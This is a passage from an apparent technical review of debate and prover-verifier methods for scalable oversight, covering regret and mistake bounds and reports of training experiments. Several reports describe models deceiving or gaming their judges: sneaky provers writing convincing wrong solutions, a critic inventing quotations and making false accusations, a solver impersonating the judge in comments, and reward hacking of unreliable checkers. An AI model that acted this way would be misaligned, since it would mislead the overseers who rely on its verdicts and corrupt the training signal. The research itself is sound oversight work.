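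Alice picks one of the four pairs of answer and argument at random and keeps it until it loses. She then discards it and picks at random from the rest. The true answer with the strong argument never loses, so she stops losing once she picks that pair. In a random order, an average of 1.5 of the other three pairs come before it. She therefore expects to lose at most 1.5 rounds however long training lasts, and no strategy can guarantee a lower expected number of losses.

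Bob's worst-case losses are the same whatever he does, so by that standard he may as well agree with everything she says. The table shows what happens if he always plays the number she answered and if he always plays the other one.

| Alice's pair | Bob always agrees | Bob always disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, strong argument | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| True answer, weak argument | Alice wins | Alice loses |
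| False answer, strong argument | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| False answer, weak argument | Alice wins | Alice loses |

The false answer with the weak argument wins against an agreeable Bob, so Alice repeats it forever once she has tried it. She starts with it one time in four, so the expected number of wrong answers in T rounds is at least T/4. She can also switch to it after losing once with the other false pair, which raises the probability that she settles on it to 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3. Over 1,000 rounds, she gives about 333 wrong answers and loses 0.25 rounds on average, so her win rate would be above 99.9%.

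If Bob always disagrees, only the true answer with the strong argument wins. Alice finds it after 1.5 losses on average, so she expects at most 1.5 wrong answers. The exact expected number is 1, because some of her losses come from giving the true answer with the weak argument.

### Adding up the regrets

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the debaters should minimize regret instead of losses. They call a round *irrefutable* if Alice gives the true answer and supports it with arguments that win whatever Bob replies. Bob would lose such a round even if he knew the judge perfectly, so they don't count it against him. If U is the number of irrefutable rounds and L_B is the number Bob loses, his regret is

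R_B = L_B − U.

Alice would never lose if she knew the judge, so her regret R_A is simply the number of rounds she loses, L_A.

These two regrets limit the number of wrong answers, M. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = L_A + L_B. Alice is right in every irrefutable round, so M ≤ T − U. Together,

M ≤ L_A + L_B − U = R_A + R_B.

In the example with four judges, a Bob who always disagrees has no regret and Alice's expected regret is at most 1.5, so the inequality gives the limit of 1.5 wrong answers. If Bob always agrees, his expected regret is about 2T/3, and the inequality gives only a weak limit.

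This inequality bounds the number of wrong answers over the whole run, while the usual no-regret theorem covers only the average of everything the players did. But it doesn't show that low regret is achievable, and a developer couldn't measure Bob's regret directly. To tell whether a round was irrefutable, the developer would have to know how the judge would have reacted to every reply Bob didn't make.

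The developer may not need to measure Bob's regret. Once Alice has made her argument, Bob keeps his regret low by winning whenever he can, and an ordinary reward for winning encourages that. In the DeepMind debate run, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob concede often early in training and rarely by the end, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. The critic who always agrees is therefore mostly a problem with using worst-case loss as a standard, and is unlikely to persist when trained by reward. A critic who learns slowly can still do harm, because whenever he misses an available refutation, a wrong answer may earn a reward.

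### Opponents with a low standard to meet

Regret also has a weakness as a worst-case standard. In another of the paper's examples, the questions are the whole numbers and one special question, e. On e, the judge ignores the debaters and announces the true answer. On every number, the true answer is 0 and the debaters know it. Alice has two arguments for 0. One guarantees that she wins, but if she uses the other, Bob can make the judge announce 1. Which argument is the right one varies from number to number without any pattern.

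If every round brings a new number and Bob always argues for 1, the verdict is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever Alice does, so she loses half of the T rounds. No strategy can guarantee her a regret below T/2.

That makes T/2 the best possible worst-case regret, and Alice can achieve it even if she plays foolishly on e. Lechner and colleagues consider an Alice who answers e by tossing a coin every time, even after the judge has announced the answer. If e comes up in every round, she is wrong in half of them on average. Her regret is T/2, Bob's is zero, and both are optimal by this standard. Debaters who cooperated to avoid wrong answers would make at most one mistake, because they would answer 0 to every number, guess once on e, and then repeat the judge's verdict.

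This example is weaker evidence against competition than it may seem. An Alice who remembers the verdict on e has the same worst-case regret, T/2, as one who tosses a coin, but she makes at most one mistake while still competing with Bob. The example proves that optimal opponents *can* fail badly, but the problem is that worst-case regret doesn't distinguish between the two Alices. Their rewards in training would differ, because an Alice who remembers wins nearly every round on e and one who tosses a coin wins only half.

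### Arguments as experiments

Cooperation here means that a single learner chooses Alice's answer and both debaters' arguments, and tries to give few wrong answers. It doesn't matter who wins, so the learner can use arguments to test the judge.

In the example with four judges, Bob could play 0 in the first two rounds while Alice tries each of her arguments once. If the judge announces 1 in either round, the true answer must be 1, because Bob never asked for that verdict. Otherwise, it must be 0. Alice answers 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, and she knows the truth from then on, so she is wrong exactly once, whichever judge is real.

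The *debate learning dimension* generalizes this count to any set of possible judges. It comes from a game in which the environment draws a tree and the learner picks a path through it. Each point in the tree holds a question, and a branch leads from it for every combination of answer and arguments the learner could choose, labelled with a verdict. Every path must fit at least one possible judge. When the path ends, the environment may name any judge that fits all the verdicts on it, and that judge determines how many of the answers were wrong. The dimension is the largest number of wrong answers that the environment can force:

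dimension = max over trees, min over paths, max over judges that fit (wrong answers).

Lechner and colleagues prove that this dimension is the best mistake limit any deterministic cooperating learner can guarantee, for debates of a fixed length with finitely many arguments. No such learner can guarantee fewer mistakes, because the environment can follow its best tree. Nothing the learner sees will then rule out the judge under whom it has made the most mistakes, so that judge may be the real one. A learner can achieve the limit by working out, for each possible move, the largest total of past and future mistakes the environment could still force, and picking the move with the smallest total. That total starts no higher than the dimension and never rises.

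The total must include past mistakes because the learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true label after every prediction, and the depth of a simpler tree, called the Littlestone dimension, gives the best limit on mistakes. The debate learning dimension is 1 in both the four-judge example and the whole-number example.

### When some verdicts are wrong

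Suppose now that the judge departs from its own rule in up to k rounds, and the debaters don't know which. Ordinary online learning copes well with such errors. For a problem of Littlestone dimension d, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, prove that the best randomized learner makes

k + Θ(√(kd) + d)

mistakes, where Θ leaves out constant factors. With d = 100 and k = 20, that is roughly 165 if the constants are 1. When k is large, the learner makes little more than one mistake per wrong label.

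In debate, the two numbers can multiply. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a set of judges with dimension d for which every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes. Their construction has one question and 4d arguments. If the true answer is 0, the judge always announces 0. If it is 1, a single secret argument makes the judge announce 1, whichever debater uses it. When no verdict is wrong, cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round, which covers all of them in 2d rounds. They make d mistakes if they alternate their answers while testing.

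If the judge wrongly announces 0 the first k times that someone uses the secret argument, the debaters can't rule out an argument until they have tried it k + 1 times, so the search takes 2d(k + 1) rounds. If the true answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even the best guesses will be wrong in about a quarter of those rounds on average, although with d = 100 the judge's verdict is wrong in fewer than one round in 200.

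Cooperating debaters can always keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd. They run 4k copies of the optimal learner and give the majority's answer. In each round, one copy chosen at random picks the arguments and receives the verdict. At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have received only correct verdicts. The chance of choosing one of these k copies is at least a quarter. A copy that has received only correct verdicts can be wrong at most d times in the rounds it learns from, so there are at most 4kd such mistakes across all the copies. Each majority mistake has at least a one-in-four chance of adding to that total, so the expected number of majority mistakes is at most 16kd.

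In the proof that mistakes can reach the order of kd, the environment hides exactly the verdicts that would have been informative. Errors fixed in advance can also cause many mistakes if there are enough of them. In another construction, every question is new, the true answer is always the same, and the judge announces it for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters who choose arguments at random and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes in total, in expectation. If the verdict is always false in a random third of rounds, the truth appears in only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of all verdicts, so the verdicts carry no information and half of all answers are wrong. If only a tenth of rounds are affected, the truth still appears 67.5% of the time, and the same method makes fewer than 17 mistakes in expectation, however long it runs.

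Learning from a teacher's explanations can also be sensitive to errors. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that mistakes a horse for a zebra and points to an earlier zebra as its reason. The teacher corrects the label and adds that the new animal has no stripes. Such explanations can reduce the number of mistakes from unlimited to one. But if the teacher sometimes errs, no general method ensures that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero.

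### What a language model already knows

A language model has read an enormous amount of human argument before debate training begins, so it can rule out most conceivable judges from the start, which probably lowers the dimension a great deal. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models which side of various moral and other subjective questions they would rather defend. When the prompt described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's own view, the models often switched to the side that judge would favour, but they seldom switched without the description. The models were clearly acting on expectations about the judge before any debate training. The experiment didn't test whether those expectations were accurate, because the AI model that judged the debates never played the character described.

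Other evidence suggests that models are better at predicting how people judge in general than how any one person judges. The models in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicted individual evaluators' verdicts far better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that always guesses each evaluator's most common verdict. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that, in a survey experiment on how accurate people think claims are, models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not reliably reproduce their size. Different models may also make the same mistakes about people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the five best AI judges agreed more with one another (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two debaters built from similar models could therefore start with the same wrong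 assumptions about a human judge.

In the theory, debaters' wrong expectations about the judge have the same effect as wrong verdicts. If the real judge isn't among those the debaters consider possible, every round in which it departs from the closest judge they do consider counts towards k. Considering fewer possible judges leaves the debaters less to learn but makes it more likely that the real one is missing. In the worst case, the loss grows with the product of k and the amount left to learn.

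Learning to persuade a particular judge was also hard in practice. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, whether or not Alice's solution was correct. He improved only slowly. When they trained him to give the verdict himself, he learned to do it accurately, so he could recognise the truth but had trouble getting this judge to accept it. They suspect the judge was too stubborn or its votes too noisy.

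### Worst cases and real judges

The lower bounds let the environment choose the questions and, in one proof, corrupt whichever verdicts matter most. Real judges err in other ways. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, so a debater could learn to cause at least some human errors.

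Such errors appear to be much more harmful than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language models whose rewards came from unreliable automatic checkers. In one experiment, reversing the checker's rewards for 40% of the training questions lowered a model's score on a maths test only from about 76% to 72%. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. These studies mostly trained single models, so they don't measure how debate would respond. They suggest that the number of wrong verdicts is a poor guide to the damage unless we also know whether the model can cause them.

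*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats human error differently. Its guarantees assume that, in each round, there is a limit on how often a check passes a false claim and a limit on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Developers could estimate these rates by testing people, but the limits must hold after every possible conversation, including one that a model has steered towards the person's weak points.

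The sets of judges in Lechner and colleagues' proofs are also tiny or deliberately patternless. In the whole-number example, learning which argument works for 17 doesn't help with 18. But a real judge who is persuaded by a clear counterexample on one question will probably be persuaded by one on the next. The proofs show that certain failures are possible, but they give no estimate of how many mistakes a language model would make with a human judge. Nobody has calculated the debate learning dimension for anything resembling a human judge. The optimal learner would also have to search through every possible future of the debate.

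Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters already aim to give true answers, and developers turned to debate because they had no direct way to reward that aim. Without labels, the reward has to come from the judge's verdicts. If both debaters were rewarded whenever the judge accepted Alice's answer, Bob would do best to agree with her, and the pair could settle on a false answer, as they did in the example with four judges. Cooperation may be more useful before the debaters start to compete, when they could try out arguments on questions with known answers to learn how the judge reacts.

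## What happened when debaters and provers were trained

In *When Debate Fails*, Hannah Guan and Charles Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol whose theorem guarantees mostly correct answers in every near-equilibrium. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was right. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the person who settles the last subclaim.

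### A prover that barely moved

A run with the smallest model lasted up to 100 iterations. The estimator was updated after every iteration and the prover after every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 updates. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far its word probabilities had drifted, barely changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, although the passage was in its prompt. The largest model took four days to run 120 iterations and showed no clear learning either.

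Guan and Hou conclude that giving a game good incentives doesn't reliably produce equilibria that gradient training can learn, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. The conclusion may well be right, since learning theory gives several reasons to expect such failures, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Guan and Hou think that small models, shallow debates and a lack of direct training in splitting claims probably contributed to the failure.

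Their other conclusion, that the agents converged to bad strategies, is hard to reconcile with the flat KL divergence, because a prover that still behaves like its starting model hasn't converged to anything. They note that a frozen prover would probably have produced similar results. The run failed without testing whether learners move towards the honest equilibrium or away from it.

The game also differed from the theorem's, in which the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Here the estimator learned from labels. Its penalty for each subclaim was (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that the subclaim was true, and y is 1 if the larger models judged it true and 0 if not. This is a reasonable shortcut, since an estimator with accurate probabilities is hard to exploit. But it requires a trusted label for every subclaim, which the protocol is meant to avoid, so even a successful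 run would have provided little evidence about training on the theorem's payoffs.

To separate these problems in future work, they suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are good, then freezing it to see whether a prover can learn against it, and only then training both together.

### Provers and verifiers in rounds

Prover-verifier training had already gone much better, on easier problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training a verifier and a prover, carrying over only the collected solutions from one round to the next. At the start of a round, the prover rarely convinced the verifier when playing the sneaky role, but it eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the correct ones it wrote in the helpful role. This took more training steps in later rounds. The time-limited contractors also became faster and more accurate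 at judging the helpful role's solutions, although the training used no human judgments.

The sneaky role might have slowed down only because it shared weights with the helpful one. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifiers and trained separate sneaky provers against them, using three different rewards. For two of these rewards, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful role's correct ones. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood every attack, each of which ran for 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute were vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

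Of all the training experiments, this one comes closest to measuring distance from an equilibrium. It measures how much a follower can still gain against a fixed leader, and that gain kept shrinking. But it covers only a few kinds of attack, and Kirchner and colleagues say their tests are far from complete.

The result also depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two had equal compute, the verifier stopped growing more robust in later rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each size, so poor settings might explain some of this.

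They have a plausible explanation for why the reward that fits their theorem trained worse than one that doesn't. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths. The theorem avoids this problem because it requires the verifier to be right about every solution a prover could write, whereas a verifier in training sees only the solutions that current and past provers wrote.

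Training for checkability also lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee avoid this loss by training the solver first and having a translator write the proof. Their solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their own version of the original method reached only 22.3%, though they acknowledge that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference.

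The near-perfect match in accuracy shows only that the translator kept the solver's answers, as its reward required. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the proofs. Their evidence that the verifier improved is that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second of two rounds than in the first.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies alternating training to competition mathematics. A verifier looks for problems in proofs, and a generator learns to write proofs that the verifier rates highly. The improved generator then produces proofs that are harder to check, which are used to train the verifier. Because verifiers sometimes report problems that aren't there, the developers added a "meta-verifier" that checks the verifier's criticisms. It serves the same purpose as the penalty for false challenges in the theory of provers rewarded for informing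 on each other. For proofs too hard to label by hand, the developers ran many verification attempts and used the results as labels.

The finished model did well on competition problems and could find faults in its own proofs. This is the best sign so far that verifier and generator can improve together at scale without people labelling each new proof. But the generator is trained to write good proofs, and no sneaky prover is trained to find bad proofs that the verifier would accept. This result therefore shows that the two models can usefully train each other, but not that the verifier would withstand a prover trained to deceive it.

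*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) includes such an adversary in a classification task where provers choose which few concepts the verifier sees. The verifier can reject the selection instead of naming a class, so it can stay sound without guessing the right class from misleading evidence. To make gradient training possible, the provers train with partial weights on many concepts, while the verifier trains on selections that either include a concept fully or leave it out. The provers therefore train on a slightly different game from the verifier.

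### Training debaters to win

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described an early attempt at self-play debate training with a trained judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this attempt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They then obtained a modest improvement themselves.

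"Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy" describes an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to debate questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. For each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that led the judge to be more confident in the debater's answer. The share of debates won against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

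A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. Training against an opponent evidently discouraged some superficial tricks. The debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the model trained alone mostly repeated the same quotations. The debater's success also carried over much better to a different judge.

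The debaters' rebuttals, however, seemed to contribute almost nothing. Judges did nearly as well when the debaters wrote their speeches without seeing each other's (75% accuracy, against 77% in ordinary debates), and one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, gave equally accurate verdicts. In the theorems, a lie fails because somebody refutes it. The improvement that Arnesen and colleagues found seems to come mostly from better evidence, so it offers little support for the claim that refutation defeats lies. Because they assigned the sides, the experiment couldn't show whether a debater free to choose would learn to give honest answers.

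Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its answer. As a baseline, they trained the same model to satisfy the same weak judge without a critic. They also trained a model directly on correct answers. Peak accuracy on new maths problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. They put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline at 99.9%, but acknowledge that their method overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

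After reaching its peak, the baseline's accuracy fell as training went on, while debate's stayed near its best. A developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that holds its peak is much more useful than the two-point difference suggests. Without a critic, the model learned to impersonate the judge or the opponent in comments in its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, such tricks did not become common.

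To find out whether the players had stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues paired Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. A steady win rate in self-play can't show that they had stopped, because both might be improving at the same pace. Alice improved against a given Bob until about 40% of the way through the run, and Bob improved against a given Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

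This is encouraging, since the 2018 proposal had no evidence that language models would converge at all. But the paired versions were at most 5% of the training run apart, so the test could miss a slow cycle. It also compares players only with versions from the same run, so it would not reveal a strong kind of criticism that every version of Bob had overlooked.

When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy began much lower, but training still raised it to about the same peak. Winning was evidently easier with a correct solution than with a deliberate error. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because the model already knew how to solve many of the problems and only had to learn to ignore an instruction.

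Bob learned to point out real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more reliable and her answers more accurate, but she too began using capital letters and making accusations. The players may have been settling near a state where Alice's answers are mostly right but much of the argument about them is dishonest.

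Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems. The solver also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and the judge's verdicts got worse. So two debate runs with similar rules can both improve answers but differ in whether their verdicts should be trusted.

### Prompting without training

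Many debate experiments don't train any models. In the recent study by Carro and colleagues, for example, the debaters were told to win, use persuasive rhetoric and never concede. Such experiments can show whether a judge benefits from a given kind of debate, but not what debaters would learn to do for reward. Instructions are a poor substitute for reward here, since Bob learned to ignore his instructions in the DeepMind run.

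Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how well a weaker model labels a stronger model's answers to programming and logic puzzles as right or wrong. Adding a critic improved the labels in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that weights performance on right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to check before a training run.

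In the successful pairings, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Accepting wrong answers would do the most harm in training because it rewards the solver for being wrong. But the critic in this study was free to agree with a solution and had no reason to do otherwise. A critic rewarded for winning would stop agreeing, as Bob did, so Elasky and colleagues measured label quality as it would be at the start of training, before the critic adapts. They leave the effects of training out of scope.

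*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by selecting from many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each player made up to 20 attempts and submitted the one that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the best critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones.

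That seems to conflict with the DeepMind run, where preliminary tests with frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn along with the solver. But picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions can exploit a judge's mistake on one question, while training can find a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks generalise, since skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at maths did. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver finds such a trick. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and doesn't regard the matter as settled.

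### Retraining one side

A trained model may give wrong answers because training stopped short of equilibrium or because it reached a bad equilibrium. Final accuracy doesn't show which happened, but a *best-response test* can help. Researchers freeze one player, train a new opponent against it with the original rewards, and measure how much more reward the new opponent gets than the old one did. They then repeat this with the roles reversed. At a Nash equilibrium, neither new player gets more reward than the one it replaced.

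Suppose that after training, the answerer in the answerer-critic game lies in 10% of debates and the critic is careful in 5%. The answerer then wins 90.55% of the time. A new critic that is always careful would cut the answerer's win rate to 82%, and a new answerer that always lies would raise it to 95.5%. Each player could gain by changing strategy, so they are not at an equilibrium, and better training of the critic might fix the problem. In the version of the game where being careful reduces the critic's payoff by 0.09, neither player can gain by changing when the answerer lies in 10% of debates and the critic is careful in one out of nine. More training would not help there, so the developer has to change the rewards.

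With language models, the test is only as reliable as the search for a better strategy. A gain proves that the players were not at an equilibrium, but finding no gain is inconclusive because the new player may have got stuck in the same place as the old one. The search should therefore run longer than the original training and start from several models, including some from outside the training run. On test problems, correct answers can help with the search, as long as the final measurement uses the game's own reward.

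Kenton and colleagues' side experiment, in which Bob learned only slowly to bring the judge to the right verdict, had some of these elements. But its frozen Alice was a standard model instead of the one trained through debate, and Bob wasn't rewarded for winning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the Bob from the debate run could have won more.

Protocols with a leader need a different version of this test. In the game where a verifier commits to checking some proofs, it could always earn more for a while by skimming, so a gain against a frozen prover doesn't rule out a Stackelberg equilibrium. The ordinary test still works for the follower, as in Kirchner and colleagues' attacks on frozen verifiers. To test the leader, a developer has to change its strategy, retrain the follower and only then compare payoffs, which takes much more training. In the earlier example of prover-estimator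 debate, the test would also have to detect gains of 2.4 millionths, which isn't practical.

If neither new player gains and the answers are still wrong, the developer can substitute an honest player. In the DeepMind set-up, the model trained on correct answers could replace Alice and play against the trained Bob.

| Does a retrained player gain? | Does inserted honest play earn more? | Likely cause of the wrong answers |
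|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Training stopped short of an equilibrium |
| No | Yes | Both searches missed a better, honest strategy |
| No | No | The judge or the rules don't reward honesty enough |

The last row needs care, because a model trained only to be correct may lose because it explains itself badly. It should first practice presenting its correct solutions to the judge. The comparison also requires problems with known answers, so a developer would have to run it on those and hope the diagnosis holds for questions where only the debate can supply a reward.
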